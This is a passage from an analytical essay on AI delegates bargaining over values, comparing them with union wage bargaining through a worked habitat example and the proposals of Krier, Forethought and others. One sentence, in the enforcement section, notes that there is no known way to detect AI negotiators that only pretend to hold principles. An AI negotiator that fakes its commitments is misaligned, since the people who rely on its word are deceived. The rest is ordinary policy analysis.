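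Members who contribute different things have no common job to set a rate for. A scientist's endorsement doesn't compete with a farmer's land, so neither person needs protection from being undercut by the other. Undercutting also makes little sense when members share an aim, because Ana would be accepting less of what she wants herself. This suggests that the standard rate is one of the wage effects less likely to carry over to bargaining over values, although a group could still set minimum terms that no member's delegate may go below.

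#### Exit by the strongest

The evidence from close American union elections suggests that older and better-paid workers often leave after a union wins. They have to find another job first, while someone with an AI delegate might only need to change a setting to leave. No labour law would stop Carla from sending her own delegate to the same charity.

That makes her a stronger threat to the group than she was in the factory. Her alternative to the uniform 76.7 hectares is now the 88 her personal delegate can win, not the 70 she has without any deal. If the group gives her 88 hectares to stay, 142 remain for Ana and Ben. Without her, those two would win 145 if their bargaining power stayed at 0.5, so keeping her is worthwhile only if her departure would cut that power below about 0.47.

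Without Carla in the group, the final results are 72.5, 72.5 and 88. The group still narrows the gap between Ana and Ben, but it cannot limit Carla's result. This suggests that value groups would narrow the spread less than unions with comparable members do, unless their size alone gives them considerable power.

If all three care only about total habitat, Carla's departure raises the total from 230 to 233, because she negotiates better than the group delegate. Ana and Ben would then welcome her leaving, but they would still fear that she might stop contributing.

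#### People outside the group

In the United States, the wage premium for union coverage offsets much of the wage compression among union members. A similar gap should open between organised and unorganised value communities. Under the variance formula given earlier, a gap of a given size adds most to overall inequality when half of all people are organised, so inequality could rise at first as group delegates spread.

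The gap may also be wider than for wages. A union's pay rise comes at least partly from the employer, so it need not leave outsiders worse off. With values, a deal between two communities can make the world worse in the eyes of a third. Ord recognises this danger but thinks it very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views take part, since many deals will also please outsiders. That condition may not hold here, because communities without delegates take no part.

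Spillovers are easier to predict when outsiders share the group's aim. A restored wetland benefits anyone who cares about wetlands, including outsiders, whereas the evidence that American unions affected non-union pay is less certain. If outsiders want houses on the wetland, the spillover is negative for them.

The threat effect that leads some employers to raise non-union pay might be stronger with AI delegates. A union campaign takes months, but delegates could find each other and combine very quickly, so the other side would have a reason to offer good terms before they organised. This is speculative, because the offer makes sense only if the other side expects a group to win more than individuals would.

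### Equal personal delegates for everyone

A group delegate might be unnecessary if everyone had a personal delegate of equal ability. *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) makes the best argument for this. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, wrote it in a personal capacity. It builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could reach a deal without regulation. AI delegates could make it cheap. For example, a delivery lorry's agent might pay the family of a child with asthma for driving past their home, or choose another route if the price was too high.

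Krier proposes that governments or charities fund baseline agents for people who cannot afford one, as they fund public defenders. People could also receive vouchers or an allowance of computing power. Each delegate could learn its owner's preferences in detail, and nobody would have to accept a majority's idea of what the group wants. If 10,000 residents objected to a factory's emissions, their agents could immediately form a coalition, which Krier calls a "digital union", and name a single price.

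The habitat example supports much of this argument. As with wages, three personal delegates with a power of 0.5 win as much in total as the group delegate, and the hectares are spread more evenly than when the group shares its gains equally.

But equal skill leaves outside options unequal. When everyone has the same bargaining power b and 100 hectares are at stake for each, the Nash formula gives

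gap in results = (1 − b) × gap in outside options

Ana and Carla start 30 hectares apart. If each has a bargaining power, b, of 0.5, their results differ by 15 hectares, and if each has 0.4, they differ by 18. The gap closes only if b reaches 1 and the other side gets nothing. Better delegates for everyone would not narrow the gap if the other side's delegate improved just as much. The surveys of wage bargaining are consistent with this pattern, since workers who believed they could easily get a better job were more likely to ask for more and to get it.

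Krier accepts much of this. He writes that the starting allocation of rights affects who ends up richer, and that a poor farmer might sell the right to clean air cheaply because they urgently need cash. He regards the allocation as a constitutional choice for democratic politics. On some community matters, everyone would have an equal vote regardless of wealth. This removes the advantage of money but again lets a majority override a minority.

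Guaranteeing everyone a baseline agent would also leave agents unequal. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish whether people have an agent at all, how good it is and how many they can run. They discuss "universal basic agency", under which everyone would be entitled to sufficiently effective agents but some people could still deploy stronger ones or more of them. They add that equal access need not bring equal benefits, because people differ in the knowledge and skills needed to turn an agent's work into results. People with few other resources may also depend more on their agents and suffer more when the agents fail.

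Krier's coalitions also bring back group bargaining. In one version, homeowners each state privately the lowest price they would accept from a developer. Software combines these into one offer, and everyone receives the same price, which amounts to a uniform rate. If the lowest prices Ana, Ben and Carla would accept are 40, 50 and 70, the common price has to be at least 70, and Ana, who has the weakest alternative, gains most. A different formula would distribute the gains differently, so someone still has to choose the formula.

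If everyone had an equally capable personal delegate, people would probably not need a permanent group delegate to remove differences in negotiating skill. They would still have reason to bargain as a group if they needed the strength of numbers, wanted to offset unequal outside options, or had to stop members from free-riding.

### What wage bargaining has and value bargaining may lack

Much of the wage compression depended on legal rules, such as those that require employers to bargain with a majority union or extend agreements to firms that never signed them. A value community generally has no such legal support, and nobody has to negotiate with its delegate.

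The other side may even be able to shut the delegate out. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) describe how websites block AI agents with technical barriers, terms of service and lawsuits. They argue that people entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to do so through an agent, and that restrictions should address concrete harms. They also expect agents to help users find common grievances and complain or leave together. But a right of access would only let a delegate make an offer, which the other side could still ignore, as employers could ignore a union's offers before the law protected unions.

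Enforcement is also uncertain. A worker can see whether the agreed pay has arrived, but Victoria cannot easily check what Paul eats. Ord points out that she must also trust that he would not have become a vegetarian anyway. This is harder to verify, because no contract can establish what someone would otherwise have done. A delegate could therefore win more by inventing a worse default. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI negotiators make values-based commitments to each other, but leaves open how to detect agents that only pretend to have principles. Forethought is more hopeful that superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable, while Krier still relies on courts.

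Strikes are just as hard to replace in bargaining over values. A strike works because the employer needs the workers' labour. A value community can withhold votes, donations or political support, but this gives it leverage only if the other side wants them. A small religious community that wants quiet on its holy day may have nothing that a distant airline needs. This suggests that joining together helps such a community much less than it helps factory workers.

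A community with nothing to withhold could make threats instead. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who does not care about animals but threatens to mistreat them unless Bob, who does, gives her what she wants. A strike takes away something the employer was getting from the workers, while Alice threatens a harm only because Bob minds it. People who care most about preventing suffering would be the easiest to exploit. A group delegate might make this worse because, as Forethought observes, coordination could make it easier to threaten a whole group with something all its members dislike.

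Even rare threats could matter a lot. Forethought calculates that if people spent 1% of all resources on carrying out threats, the value of the future would fall by only 2 percentage points for someone who weighs good and bad equally. For someone who gives bad things 100 times as much weight, the whole future would be worse than nothing. The spread between their outcomes would be very large, and no sharing rule within either person's community would reduce it.

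Wage compression also depended on a common employer. A union can even out pay because one firm or one employers' association pays all its members, and the maximum salary in basketball has lasted partly because stars have no comparable employer elsewhere. Ana, Ben and Carla similarly all face the same housing charity. If each of them faced a different landowner, Carla's concessions would not help Ana unless the landowners could compensate one another.

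Studies of wage spread leave out the employer's profit, but the housing charity's result also counts here because the charity has values of its own. It gets 90 hectares when the three conservationists use personal delegates and 70 when they use a group delegate. In this example, the group delegate brings all four parties closer together in hectares. If the charity had got 60 with personal delegates, the same loss of 20 would have left it further behind everyone else, even as the three conservationists became equal.
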